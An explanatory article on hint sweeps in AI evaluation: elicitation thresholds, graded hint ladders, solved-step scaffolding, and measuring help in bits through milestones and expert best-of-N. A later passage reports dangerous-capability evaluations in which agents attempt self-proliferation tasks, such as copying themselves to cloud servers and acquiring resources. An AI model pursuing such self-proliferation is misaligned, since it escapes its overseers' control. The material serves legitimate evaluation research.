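# Hint sweeps in AI evaluation: finding the smallest hint that lets a model succeed, and what that threshold shows

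## What a hint sweep is and why evaluators run one

A hint sweep is a test in which an evaluator gives an AI model the same task several times, with more help each time, and records the smallest amount of help at which the model succeeds. Suppose an evaluator prepares four versions of a question that asks a small language model for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13.

| Hint level | What the prompt adds | Result |
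|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Wrong |
| 1 | The concept: Fermat's little theorem applies | Wrong |
| 2 | The method: divide the exponent by 12 and raise 7 to the remainder instead | Right |
| 3 | A partial solution: 7¹⁰⁰ leaves the same remainder as 7⁴, and 7² leaves 10 | Right |

By Fermat's little theorem, 7¹² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. Since 100 = 8 × 12 + 4, 7¹⁰⁰ leaves the same remainder as 7⁴, so the answer is 9. A conventional test would have stopped at the first row and recorded a failure. The sweep also shows that naming the theorem was not enough, but that the model can carry out the method once the prompt states it.

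### Basic terms

Evaluators run hint sweeps because a model's capability and its observed performance can differ. *Capability* is what a model can do under conditions that a user could realistically arrange. *Observed performance* is what it did in one test, with a particular prompt, set of tools and number of attempts. A model can fail a task it is capable of doing because it misreads the question, doesn't recall a relevant fact, or answers in a form that the grader rejects. *Elicitation* is getting a model to show an ability it has, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task).

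A *hint* is any information about the task or its solution that the unaided version of the task does not contain. A *hint level* is a position on an ordered scale of hints, with level zero as the unaided task. The evaluator varies the hint level and holds everything else fixed, but must first decide what counts as unaided. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) is a collection of 23,777 human-written puzzles, some of which come with hints from the person who posed them. The researchers ran models on a pilot set with those hints shown and withheld. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 55.3% of 38 such puzzles with the hints and 44.7% without, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 50.0% to 35.0% on 40. On more than 200 puzzles without hints, neither model's score changed by more than 1.4 points between the two runs. The drops are rough estimates, because they amount to only four puzzles for Sol and six for Opus,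 and scores on 40 puzzles fluctuate more than scores on 200. Still, an evaluator who counted the puzzles with their posted hints as the unaided task would probably start from a noticeably higher score.

The *success curve* plots a model's probability of success against hint level. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) gives this curve for three small Llama models on 776 grade-school mathematics problems. All three received hints from the same larger model, at sizes from 10% to 90%. For the 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 42.8% without a hint to 76.0% with the longest hint. It rose from 77.5% to 94.1% for the 3-billion model and from 84.8% to 95.2% for the 8-billion model.

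The *elicitation threshold* reduces a curve to a single number: the smallest tested hint level at which success meets a criterion stated in advance. If the criterion is 89% accuracy, the threshold is a 30% hint for the 8-billion model and a 70% hint for the 3-billion model, while the 1-billion model doesn't reach the criterion at any tested level. If the criterion is 75%, the two larger models reach it with no hint and the smallest reaches it with a 90% hint. The evaluator has to set the criterion before seeing the scores because curves are not perfectly regular, and choosing it afterward would let the evaluator move the threshold at will. For example, the 8-billion model scored 87.8% with a 10% hint and 86.2% with a 20% hint, a dip that chance could produce on 776 problems.

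A success curve can describe one task or the average over many, and curves for single tasks are more erratic. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models growing portions of a worked solution and found that average accuracy on a benchmark rose smoothly with the hint level for every model they tested. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), the hints were successive "episodes" of a chain of reasoning, and only 25–32% of problems showed continuous success, in which a model that succeeds with a given number of episodes also succeeds with one more. On the rest, extra episodes sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. The threshold for a single problem is therefore the lowest hint level that worked, and the model may still fail at higher levels.

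### Hints that remind and hints that supply

Hints help in two ways. A *reminding hint* helps the model recall something it already knows, or states what the task requires, such as the form of the answer. A *supplying hint* does part of the task for the model by providing an intermediate result, or a method that the model could not have produced.

Two models that fail the remainder problem at levels 0 and 1 and succeed at level 2 both have a threshold of 2, but they may have succeeded for different reasons. Suppose the evaluator asks each model, in a separate conversation, how to reduce a large exponent in a problem of this type, and only one explains it correctly. For that model, the level-2 hint was a reminder and the original failure was a failure of elicitation, so a general instruction to list the relevant theorems before starting might have worked too. The other model's success shows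 only that it can carry out a stated method, which is a narrower ability than solving the problem. An evaluator can't tell from the hint's wording which case applies, because a hint that reminds one model of the method may be new information to another.

A single scale of hints can start with reminders and end by giving the answer. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a programming tutor with eight levels of help. The lowest three are encouragement, a clearer statement of the problem, and a pointer to the relevant concept. The next five are a leading question about the next step, the approach in words, a worked example on a different problem, code with the key lines left blank, and the full solution. A student who needs the problem restated and one who needs the code with blanks have both needed a hint, but only the second has received part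 of the program.

In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues at IBM (2026) tested hints that help entirely by supplying parts of the solution. They had a strong model split each benchmark problem into steps and solve them. They then gave the model under test the first step solved, the first two solved, and so on, always leaving it the last step. Their example is a word problem about a woman who sells the eggs she does not use, which takes an addition (eggs used), a subtraction (eggs left) and a multiplication (money earned). The model fails unaided and fails again when given the sum, but reaches the correct $18 when also given the number of eggs left, which leaves it only the multiplication. When the researchers replaced the supplied values with uninformative placeholder text, accuracy in three models fell from 100% to about 12%, so nearly all the help came from the values. An and colleagues therefore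 warn that higher scores with this kind of help do not reflect improved capability.

*Hint Tuning* interprets its data more generously, treating hints as "activators" of latent ability. It bases this on the findings that 36–50% of problems needed no hint, another 23–33% became solvable with a few episodes of reasoning, and the critical steps were concentrated early in the chain. That interpretation may be right for many of the problems. But the opening of a good chain of reasoning often contains the decisive idea, and even a short hint that includes this idea gives the model part of the solution. The early position of the critical steps is therefore weak evidence that hints only activated an ability the model already had.

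Using a hint also takes ability. In the Llama comparison, the 1-billion-parameter model with a 90% hint (76.0%) still scored below the 3-billion-parameter model with no hint (77.5%). Van Adrichem and colleagues found a more extreme case in Delphi, a series of language models trained in the same way at increasing scale. The weaker Delphi models scored at most 12% even when the prompt contained the entire worked solution, reworded to avoid stating the final answer. If no tested hint level meets the criterion, the model may lack the ability that the task tests, or it may be unable to read and apply the hint.

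### Three uses

The most direct use of a hint sweep is to diagnose failures. When a model gets a problem wrong, An and colleagues record the smallest number of solved steps that leads it to a right answer. They assign 0 to problems the model solves alone and −1 to those it gets wrong even with every step but the last. These values can reveal differences between models with similar ordinary scores. On a benchmark of reasoning about dates and durations, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B scored 31.84% and IBM's Granite-3.3-8B scored 32.46%. But on 65 of the problems, which combine overlapping time spans with counting free slots, the Qwen model still failed 15 when given every step but the last, while the Granite model failed 5. The researchers took one answer at each hint level, so a single lucky answer can set the value for a problem. Counts over dozens of problems are therefore more trustworthy than the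 value for any one of them.

A sweep can also distinguish between models that score about the same on an unaided test. A model that is close to solving a set of problems and one that is nowhere near it can both score near zero, a range called the *floor*. On grade-school mathematics problems, the Delphi models stay at the floor until their training compute reaches 10²² floating-point operations. When van Adrichem and colleagues put the worked solution in the prompt with a random half of its words blanked out, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones. The models already differed without the hint, but the test was too hard to show it.

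Evaluators also use the threshold to judge how close a model is to succeeding unaided. A model that needs only the name of a theorem seems closer than one that needs most of the proof. Van Adrichem and colleagues offer some support for this reading. In their data, raising the hint level had much the same effect on accuracy as increasing model scale, with a roughly constant trade-off between the two. A low threshold would then suggest that a moderately larger model of the same family could manage without the hint. They found this relationship on mathematics problems and expert-level academic questions that a model answers in a single turn, but did not test it on safety evaluations, where knowing how close a model is to succeeding matters most. A low threshold on a safety evaluation is also a more immediate concern, because if a model lacks only one sentence of expert advice, a user with a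 little expertise can supply it.

### Origins in educational testing and psychophysics

Judging learners by how much help they need goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who developed the idea in the years before his death in 1934. *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (Vygotsky, 2017, in English translation) describes two children whom ordinary tests place at a mental age of seven. With leading questions, examples and demonstrations, one solves problems two years ahead of that level and the other only six months ahead. Vygotsky called the distance between what a child can solve alone and what the child can solve with guidance the zone of proximal development ("proximate" in this translation). He held that it predicts the child's next stage, because children go on to do alone what they can now do only with help. His *The Dynamics of the Schoolchild's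 Mental Development* criticizes tests of school readiness for crediting children only with problems they solved independently.

Vygotsky's opponents thought that help spoils a test, because a child who follows a demonstration may only be imitating. Vygotsky replied that imitation has limits. He read Wolfgang Köhler's experiments as showing that animals can imitate only actions already within their reach. Children can go further, but not without limit, so their success under guidance is evidence about their abilities. This argument only partly applies to language models. A model can copy an answer from its prompt without understanding the problem, so the argument fails for the strongest hints. A trained model also doesn't mature by itself, so "tomorrow" has to mean a later model, or the same model under better elicitation.

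Joseph Campione and Ann Brown, two American psychologists, turned the idea into a measurement. Their *Dynamic assessment* (1985) is part of their work on graduated prompts, in which the tester gives a fixed series of increasingly explicit hints and scores the learner by the number needed. Ordinary tests record only whether the learner succeeds unaided. Educational researchers especially value graduated prompts for telling apart children at the bottom of the scale, which is the same floor problem that evaluators face with models. The method never became common. *Dynamic Testing of Instructional Needs* (2025), a trial of a shorter form, notes that people usually blame the time and labour of giving such tests. This obstacle largely disappears with a language model, because a program can deliver every hint and start each attempt with no memory of the last. Some AI researchers explicitly draw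 on this tradition. An and colleagues, for example, cite Vygotsky for the view that competence includes what a learner can achieve with guidance.

The threshold on a curve has a precedent in psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, which Gustav Fechner founded in 1860. To find the faintest tone a listener can hear, an experimenter plays tones of several intensities many times and records how often the listener reports hearing each one. The detection rate rises gradually with intensity, so the experimenter has to choose a point on the curve as the threshold, by convention often the intensity the listener detects half the time. A hint sweep has the same form, with hint level in place of loudness and correct answers in place of detections. However, loudness has a physical unit, while the four hints in the remainder problem have only an order, so we can't assume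 that the step from concept to method is as large as the step from method to partial solution.

Evaluators usually read an elicitation threshold as a lower bound on capability, meaning that the model can do at least this well with a hint of that size. With a better prompt, more attempts or fine-tuning, the model might do as well with a smaller hint or none.

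## Building an ordered set of hints

An elicitation threshold is a position on a scale the evaluator built, so its meaning depends on the hints they chose. Two evaluators who write different hints for the same task can get different thresholds for the same model without either making a mistake.

### From a task to a scale

In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) give a model hints during training on problems that it otherwise fails at every attempt. They illustrate these hints with the competition problem of finding the sum of all integer bases b greater than 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b.

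The evaluator first fixes the unaided task's exact wording, answer format, tools and number of attempts. Tools matter in this example because a model that can run code could try every base up to 100. The unaided prompt should also include the format instructions. If they appeared only at level 1, the evaluator would mistake a formatting problem for a need for mathematical help. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a related training method, describes "pseudo-hard" problems that a model fails at first for reasons such as an unfamiliar output format.

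The evaluator then solves the task and lists what a solver has to find out:

1. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7.
2. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the first number divides the second exactly when b + 7 divides 56.
3. Since b is greater than 9, b + 7 is greater than 16.
4. The divisors of 56 above 16 are 28 and 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the sum is 70.

The fourth item contains the answer, so no hint should include all of it. It also helps to look for other solutions. The quotient of the two numbers must be a whole number below 9, and a solver who tests the eight candidates finds the same two bases without using the number 56. For a model that takes this route, a hint about 56 may be useless or distracting.

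Evaluators next choose the order in which to reveal the items, usually going from general to specific or following the order of the solution. Each level should contain everything in the level below it. Otherwise, a model that succeeds at level 2 may fail at level 3 because level 3 leaves out information that level 2 included. Nesting the levels rules out this cause, although a model can still fail at a higher level because the extra text misled it.

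### Written ladders

In a written ladder, a person or a model writes a separate text for each level. Liao and colleagues have the model being trained write its own hints from a reference solution. They prompt it for a minimal hint that points to the key concept, a medium hint that gives more direction on the method, and a detailed hint that still leaves the student to finish the problem. Each hint must build on the one before, and none may give the final answer.

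Zhang and colleagues had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write three kinds of hints: the concept or formula needed, a plan for the solution, and the calculation steps. When every unaided attempt at a problem fails, their program adds these hints in that order, a piece at a time, and stops at the first success. This is close to a hint sweep, though stopping at the first success can make a threshold look lower than it is. Both groups use the hints for training and then test the model without them, so their results show how well a model learns from a set of hints but give little information about how accurately it answers at each hint level.

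The eight-level programming tutor that Pisan describes would need some changes before an evaluator could use it as a scale. Its lowest level is encouragement, which contains no information about the task and so isn't a hint. Another level replaces the description of the approach from the level below with a worked example on a different problem, whereas a nested scale would keep the description and add the example. The ban on program code in the lowest five levels is worth copying, because it lets a simple program catch many hints that reveal too much. Pisan needed such checks because the tutor kept helping too much. Even after he stopped it from giving whole solutions, it named the exact bug in a student's code. A model that writes hints for an evaluation could also reveal too much, for instance by including the method in a hint that should only name the concept.

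Written hint ladders take the most labour, but their thresholds are the easiest to interpret. A reader who has never seen the task can understand a result such as "the model needed the concept but not the plan".

### Cumulative solved steps

An and colleagues automated the work in STaD. Each level reveals one more solved step, and the model always does the last step itself, so a problem with K steps yields K − 1 hinted versions. A teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, produces the solved steps. Its instructions are to use at most six steps, each with one operation, and to rewrite the question to include the finished steps.

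One example in their instructions to the teacher asks how much profit a man made if he bought a house for $80,000 and spent $50,000 on repairs, which increased its value by 150%. With two steps solved, the rewritten question states that he spent $130,000 in total and that the value rose by $120,000 from an original $80,000. The solver only has to add $80,000 and $120,000 and subtract $130,000, for a profit of $70,000. Besides doing some of the arithmetic, this hint shows that the 150% applies to the purchase price and not to the price plus repairs, which a solver of the original problem has to decide.

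A wrong intermediate value would make a hint misleading, so the researchers keep a problem only if the teacher answers every hinted version of it correctly. This filter kept 1,448 of 1,850 problems in ToT Arithmetic (dates and durations), 1,176 of 1,319 in GSM8K (grade-school math), and 773 of 1,324 in Math-Hard (competition math). It probably also removes problems that are hard for the teacher. IBM's Granite-3.3-8B scored 46.44% unaided on the remaining Math-Hard problems, compared with 36.63% on the full set, so thresholds on this benchmark apply to an easier set of problems. The difference was less than 2.4 points on the other two benchmarks.

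The researchers tested two sizes each of Qwen2.5, Granite 3.3 and Llama 3, all with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Without hints, accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% on GSM8K, from 18% to 46% on ToT Arithmetic and from 25% to 46% on Math-Hard. The researchers call the number of solved steps a model needed to succeed the minimum scaffolding level, k. Hints helped most on the two harder benchmarks. On Math-Hard, models most often needed the step that translates a word problem into algebra.

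The clearest differences appear among problems that need the same sequence of skills. The table covers 61 ToT Arithmetic problems that involve converting units, calculating twice with durations, converting back, and writing the answer in JSON, a structured text format.

| Model | Solved unaided | Solved with hints | Never solved | Mean k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46% | 52% | 2% | 1.90 |
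| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 33% | 0% | 1.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 31% | 59% | 3.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 59% | 28% | 3.44 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 10% | 59% | 31% | 3.19 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 21% | 79% | 0% | 1.97 |

The mean k covers only the problems that a model solved with hints. Llama-3.2-3B's mean of 3.68 therefore comes from 19 of the 61 problems, and leaves out those it solved without hints and the majority it never solved. The last step is also a poor place to end the scale. With four of the five steps solved, the question already contains the calculated result and the model only has to put it into JSON, so a model that first succeeds at level 4 has shown only that it can format an answer. Llama-3.2-3B failed 36 problems even with the arithmetic done, probably at least in part because it had trouble with the format or the rewritten question. An evaluator could avoid this by dropping steps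 that only format the answer before numbering the levels.

The placeholder test was meant to show whether the revealed values helped or whether the rewriting alone did. An and colleagues selected ToT Arithmetic problems that a model had failed unaided but solved at some hint level, then replaced the revealed values at that level with placeholders. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 12%. The selection guarantees 0% without the hint and 100% with it, so only the placeholder scores are new measurements. With placeholders, Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.6% on 538 problems, Llama-3.1-8B 14.4% on 515, and Granite-3.3-8B 13.3% on 616.

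The test doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the benefit of their hints is distinct from information leakage. It indicates that most of the benefit came from the values, which is also what one would expect if the values gave away too much of the task. The test may also understate how much the rewriting helps. In the house example, the rewritten question no longer mentions the $50,000 for repairs, so nobody can solve it if placeholders replace the new figures. A better matched control would leave the original question intact and add the placeholder text after it.

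The choice of teacher also affects the results. When the researchers repeated the ToT Arithmetic analysis with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher, an average of 3.7 of each model's five most frequent sticking points stayed the same. The number of problems assigned to each sticking point changed more. For example, the number of problems where Qwen2.5-3B got stuck on reading dates and times from ordinary language rose from 43 to 78. The broad pattern of weaknesses therefore seems more reliable than the counts.

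### Truncated and masked solutions

Van Adrichem and colleagues varied the hint level by showing the model different fractions, H, of a reference solution that left out the final answer. In *truncation*, the prompt contains the first part of the solution, cut off between two words. In *masking*, it contains the whole solution with randomly selected words hidden, so that a fraction H remains visible. They tested values of H from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At 0 they left out the hint, because a fully masked solution would be only a string of mask markers.

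Truncated hints are nested automatically. Masked hints are nested only if the evaluator puts the words in one random order and reveals them in that order at every level. If the evaluator made a new random selection for each level, the 60% hint could omit a crucial number that the 50% hint included.

With masking, accuracy climbed steadily as H rose, but with truncation it changed little until most of the solution was visible. One likely reason is that truncation hides every later step, while masking leaves traces of all of them. Repetition adds to this effect. The reference solution to the number-base problem mentions 56 five times. If each mention is a separate word and half the words are visible, the chance that at least one mention is visible is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. With a tenth of the words visible, it is still about 41%.

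These methods make it easy to test many levels on thousands of problems, which is why van Adrichem and colleagues could use them for forecasting. But the levels are hard to interpret. An evaluator can't tell from a threshold of 0.6 which idea the model was missing. A truncated solution also favours one route through the problem. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to training methods that force a model to continue from the opening of someone else's solution, and prefer hints that act as "signposts". The objection is weaker when the partial solution is only part of the prompt, since the model can ignore it and start afresh. But a model that would have tested quotients in the number-base problem still gets little help from half a solution about divisors of 56.

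### The same level can mean different amounts of help

The table below gives two scales for the number-base problem. The written ladder condenses the three hints from Liao and colleagues. For the truncated solution, suppose the evaluator writes six lines and shows two at level 1, four at level 2 and five at level 3, always withholding the line with the answer.

| Level | Written ladder | Truncated solution |
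|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrite both numbers in terms of b, and restate the condition using linear expressions | 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7, so b + 7 must divide 9b + 7 |
| 2 | If b + 7 divides 9b + 7, it also divides any combination of the two that cancels b | Also: 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide 56; since b > 9, b + 7 > 16 |
| 3 | Subtract 9(b + 7) from 9b + 7, list the divisors of the resulting constant, and keep those that give b > 9 | Also: the divisors of 56 above 16 are 28 and 56 |

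At level 2, the written ladder gives an idea, and the model still has to cancel b and find the 56. The truncated solution gives the 56 and the lower limit, so the model only has to check a short list of divisors. A model that always gets the subtraction wrong would have a threshold of 2 on the truncated solution but might fail at every level of the written ladder, because even the third hint leaves the subtraction to the model. Level 2 of the truncated solution still doesn't match level 3 of the written ladder, because the third written hint tells the model to list the divisors, while the truncated solution leaves the model to work out that step.

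Even within a single method, the same hint level can reveal different amounts of the solution. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, uses four in muffins, and sells the rest for $2 each. An and colleagues divide the problem into three steps in one illustration and five in another. In the three-step version, level 2 reveals that nine eggs are left. In the five-step version, level 2 reveals the 13 eggs left after breakfast, and level 3 reveals the nine left after the muffins. Levels 1 and 4 add nothing, because level 1 repeats the 16 eggs stated in the question and level 4 repeats the nine from level 3.

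Hint levels are therefore *ordinal*, so an evaluator can say which of two levels gives more help, but not how much more. Expressing a level as a fraction of the words doesn't change this, because the slow start of the truncation curves suggests that early words help less than later ones. Averages of levels are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the STaD data, k = 2 is the highest possible level for a problem with three steps, but less than halfway through the hints for one with six. It is safer to report the share of problems that a model solves at or below each level, and to compare models only on identical hints.

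### Gaps between levels

If a model has a threshold of 2, the smallest sufficient hint lies somewhere between the level-1 and level-2 hints. In the truncated solution above, level 2 adds both the number 56 and the lower limit on b, so the evaluator can't tell which one the model needed. The evaluator could find out by splitting them into separate levels, which would take one more set of runs.

On scheduling problems in ToT Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 22% of the time when the hint gave only the periods when everyone was free, and 44% when it also gave the possible meeting slots. If the researchers had tested only the larger hint, they would have missed that about half of these successes needed less help. Their limit of six steps may also make the gaps between hints widest on the hardest problems. The Math-Hard problems averaged 5.48 steps, close to the limit, so the teacher probably had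 to combine several operations into one step for the longest solutions. Zhang and colleagues narrow the gaps by dividing each kind of hint into smaller pieces. An evaluator can run a small pilot and add levels only where success jumps.

### The order of hints

Suppose a model gets the algebra of the number-base problem right but overlooks the condition that b is greater than 9, so it includes bases 1 and 7 and answers 78 instead of 70. Its threshold is 1 if the evaluator puts a reminder of this condition at level 1, but 3 if the reminder comes at level 3, after the meaning of the numerals and the reduction to 56. The model needs only the reminder in both cases, but a threshold of 3 makes it look as though it needs most of the solution.

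Scales made of cumulative steps have this problem by design. A model that can do every step except the third must also receive the first two, so the evaluator records k = 3. An and colleagues accept this to study how skills combine, and acknowledge that it makes failures harder to attribute to a single skill. They also give models each step as a separate question, which shows whether a model can do the step but takes it out of context.

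A more direct check is to test the model with every combination of the pieces of information. The number-base problem has three pieces that an evaluator can reveal (the meaning of the numerals, the reduction to 56 and the lower limit), which makes eight combinations, including the unaided task. Six pieces would make 64, so for longer tasks it is more practical to reveal the pieces in a second order and see whether the threshold changes.

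The best order depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Ordering hints from general to specific helps show how much expertise a user would have to supply, while ordering them by the steps of the solution helps show where the model's reasoning fails. Security benchmarks such as CyberGym instead add documents about a software flaw one at a time.

### The wording of hints

Two hints with the same content can differ in wording, length and position in the prompt. If rewording a hint changes whether the model succeeds, the threshold depends partly on how the evaluator wrote the hint. The placeholder test gives some reason for concern, because about 12% of the models' failures turned into successes after a rewrite that revealed no values. The models always chose the most probable next word, so their answers to a fixed prompt don't vary by chance.

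In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that a hint's effect also depends on the text around it. They tested Llama-3.1-70B on ToolQA, a set of questions that a model answers by looking up information with software tools. The model succeeded on 66.1% of tasks when given descriptions of the relevant tools, and on 96.9% when also given advice and examples for that type of task. When the researchers combined the hints for all task types into one long prompt, success fell to 88.4%, although the prompt still covered the task at hand. They also had to adjust the combined hints separately for each model, which suggests that wording that works for one model may not work for another.

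They then trained the model to behave as if it had the hints. After one round of training, it succeeded on 91.8% of tasks with no hints in its prompt. Comparing this score with that of a model trained on reworded hints would show whether wording affects training. It wouldn't show whether wording matters when a model reads the hints during a test, or whether a shorter hint would have been enough. Better wording also couldn't raise a score above 90% by much.

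A rephrasing test for a hint sweep should use the hints near the threshold, where small changes in wording are most likely to affect the result. The evaluator writes several versions of each hint, checks that they contain the same information, and runs the model on all of them. If the threshold varies between versions, the evaluator should report the range.

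## Measuring the size of a hint in bits

Hint levels are only ordinal, so an evaluator can't add them up or compare them across tasks. The *bit*, a unit from information theory, makes both possible because it means the same for the name of a theorem as for a line of code. The number of bits in a hint depends on how likely the model was to come up with the hint's content by itself.

### Surprisal

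The *surprisal* of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits. It is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 10 bits for 1/1,024, and 0 bits for a certain event. Suppose an evaluator asks a model many times which theorem would help to find the remainder of 7¹⁰⁰ divided by 13, and the model names Fermat's little theorem in a quarter of its answers. A hint that names the theorem then has a size of 2 bits for that model. For a model that names the theorem in one answer out of 64, the same hint has a size of 6 bits.

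The probabilities of successive events multiply, so their surprisals add. If the first model would state the right method half the time once it has the theorem, including the method in the hint adds 1 bit, for a total of 3. Each probability must be conditional on what the prompt already contains, so a hint that only repeats part of the question, like the 16 eggs in the duck problem, adds 0 bits.

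Surprisal doesn't show whether a hint supplied new information or prompted the model to use something it had already learned, because a model may have learned a theorem well and still rarely produce it without a hint. Surprisal also doesn't measure usefulness, since ten random digits carry about 33 bits but don't help the model solve the problem.

### Multiplying success rates across milestones

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) applies this arithmetic to AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The aim is to estimate success rates too low to measure by running the whole task. The paper's first method divides a task into *milestones* that the agent must pass in order. The evaluator starts the agent several times from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone, records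 how often it passes, and multiplies the rates.

If an agent passes each of two milestones one time in 20, it should complete the task one time in 400. A hundred runs of the whole task would have a 78% chance of producing no successes. A hundred runs at each milestone would produce about five successes at each, and the product of the two rates would vary far less between evaluations than the rate measured on whole-task runs. Each milestone's success rate corresponds to 4.32 bits, and the task's to 8.64 bits.

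A prepared state is a hint, since the agent receives finished work, much like the solved steps in STaD. Multiplying the milestone success rates gives the exact full-task rate only if the second rate is measured from states the agent would have reached by itself. Højmark and colleagues (2024) tested this on ten short tasks. In one of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to edit a program, run it, and edit it again based on the output. It completed the task in 1% of full runs. It passed the first milestone in seven of 100 runs, all with poor code. The product of the two rates was 0.1% when the researchers started the second milestone from that code, and 4.3% when they started it from code written by a person.

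The method also misses solutions that don't follow the milestones. One of Phuong and colleagues' tasks has the agent sign up for an online service and then install a web framework, although either order would work. Højmark and colleagues found that milestone estimates matched the measured rates fairly well when they counted only runs that passed every milestone in order. When they counted every run with the right final answer, the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on seven of the ten tasks. On a problem about quantities of freon, GPT-4o answered correctly in 91% of runs, but the milestone estimate was 56%.

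A third failure occurs when milestones share a cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one hidden condition determines whether all attempts in a run succeed or all fail. Suppose the condition for success holds in one run out of ten. Testing two milestones separately gives a pass rate of 1/10 for each, and multiplying these gives 1/100. But an agent that passes the first milestone always passes the second, so the true rate of passing both is 1/10.

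An unrepresentative starting state can make the estimate too high or too low. Overlooked routes and shared causes of this kind make it too low, which is the more dangerous error when the evaluator hopes the agent can't do the task.

### Expert best-of-N

If the agent fails a milestone in every run, the product is zero and doesn't show how close the agent came. In that case, Phuong and colleagues use *expert best-of-N*, which measures how much a person has to steer the agent. At each step, the evaluator samples N possible next actions from the model, removes duplicates, and ranks the rest by the probability the model gives them. An expert reads down the list and picks the first action that makes progress. If that action is at rank i, the help counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. The agent carries out the action, and the procedure repeats until the milestone is complete.

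This number of bits is the surprisal of rank i under a fixed *prior*, a set of probabilities chosen before seeing the expert's picks. The prior gives rank i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1). The sum over all ranks is (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …. Everything after the initial 1 cancels, so the probabilities sum to 1.

| Rank of the chosen action | Prior probability | Cost in bits |
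|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 3.58 |
| 10 | 1/110 | 6.78 |

The number of bits depends on the choice of prior. If each rank were half as likely as the one before, rank 1 would still count as 1 bit, but rank 10 would count as 10. Phuong and colleagues' prior falls more slowly, so a useful action far down the list counts as fewer bits.

If none of the N candidates makes progress, the evaluator can, as a last resort, take a solution written by a person and compute, word by word, the probability that the model would have produced its actions. This probability covers only one of many solutions, in one wording, so an estimate based on it can greatly overstate the help the model needs.

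*Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report on a family of open models, gives results for ten tasks related to self-proliferation, an agent's ability to set up copies of itself on other machines and get the resources to keep them running. The tasks include installing a Bitcoin wallet and setting up an open-source language model on a cloud server.

| Model | Tasks completed | Milestones passed | Expert bits for all tasks |
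|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |

All three models complete few or none of the tasks, but their bit totals rank them in the same order as the milestones do. Beyond that ranking, the totals are hard to interpret. An expert would have to pick the tenth-ranked action more than 1,900 times to reach 13,026 bits, so much of the total probably comes from the bits counted for human-written solutions. One or two long tasks can also account for most of a sum over ten, and a 15% gap between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro doesn't mean that Gemini 1.5 Pro is 15% closer to succeeding.

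### The charge for steps that need no help

Expert best-of-N adds 1 bit per step even when the model's top-ranked action is right. On a task with 20 easy steps, a model that never needs correction still scores 20 bits. As a probability, that is 2⁻²⁰, or about a one-in-a-million chance of success, although the model would succeed every time. A three-step task on which the expert has to go down to rank 10 at every step scores 20.3 bits. The two tasks therefore look about equally hard, although the model can do the first and would probably fail the second.

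No formula can correct this from the total alone. Højmark and colleagues point out that an evaluator could add trivial steps, such as printing a line of text, to the end of an easy task until its total matched a hard task's. The easy task's success rate would barely change.

The distortion was large even on their short tasks. In one, the agent submits the number 1, then keeps doubling it and submitting the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed this task in 96% of runs, but its expert bits implied a success rate of 0.4%, the rate that eight top-ranked choices in a row would give. GPT-4o completed the freon problem with all its milestones in 58% of runs, but its bits implied 0.2%. The implied rate was below the measured rate on all ten tasks.

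The reason is that the prior describes an agent that ranks its possible actions by preference and then passes over the first one half the time. The prior has to give rank 1 more probability and the other ranks less. Subtracting one bit at every step would not work, because it would double every probability in the prior and make them sum to 2. If rank 1 has a probability of 0.95, an easy step takes 0.074 bits and 20 of them take 1.5 bits, which implies a success rate of 36%. That is much closer to the truth, but still too low for a model that never fails.

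Højmark and colleagues replace the prior with a measurement. Their expert counts how many of the N sampled actions make progress, uses that fraction as the success rate for the step, and continues from the best action. This gave an estimate of 98% on the doubling task, close to the measured 96%, but only 24% on the freon problem. One possible reason is that the method assumes an agent never recovers from an action the expert didn't count as progress, for example by reading the error message and trying again.

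### Priced Guidance

Another solution is to measure a hint using the model's own probabilities. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) tests how much information a model needs to arrive at the main idea of a research paper it has not seen. The model under test, called the generator, writes multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, the guide, has access to the paper and can communicate only by choosing answers. An answer to which the generator gave probability p counts as −log₂ p bits. When the generator proposes an idea, a third model judges whether it matches the paper's.

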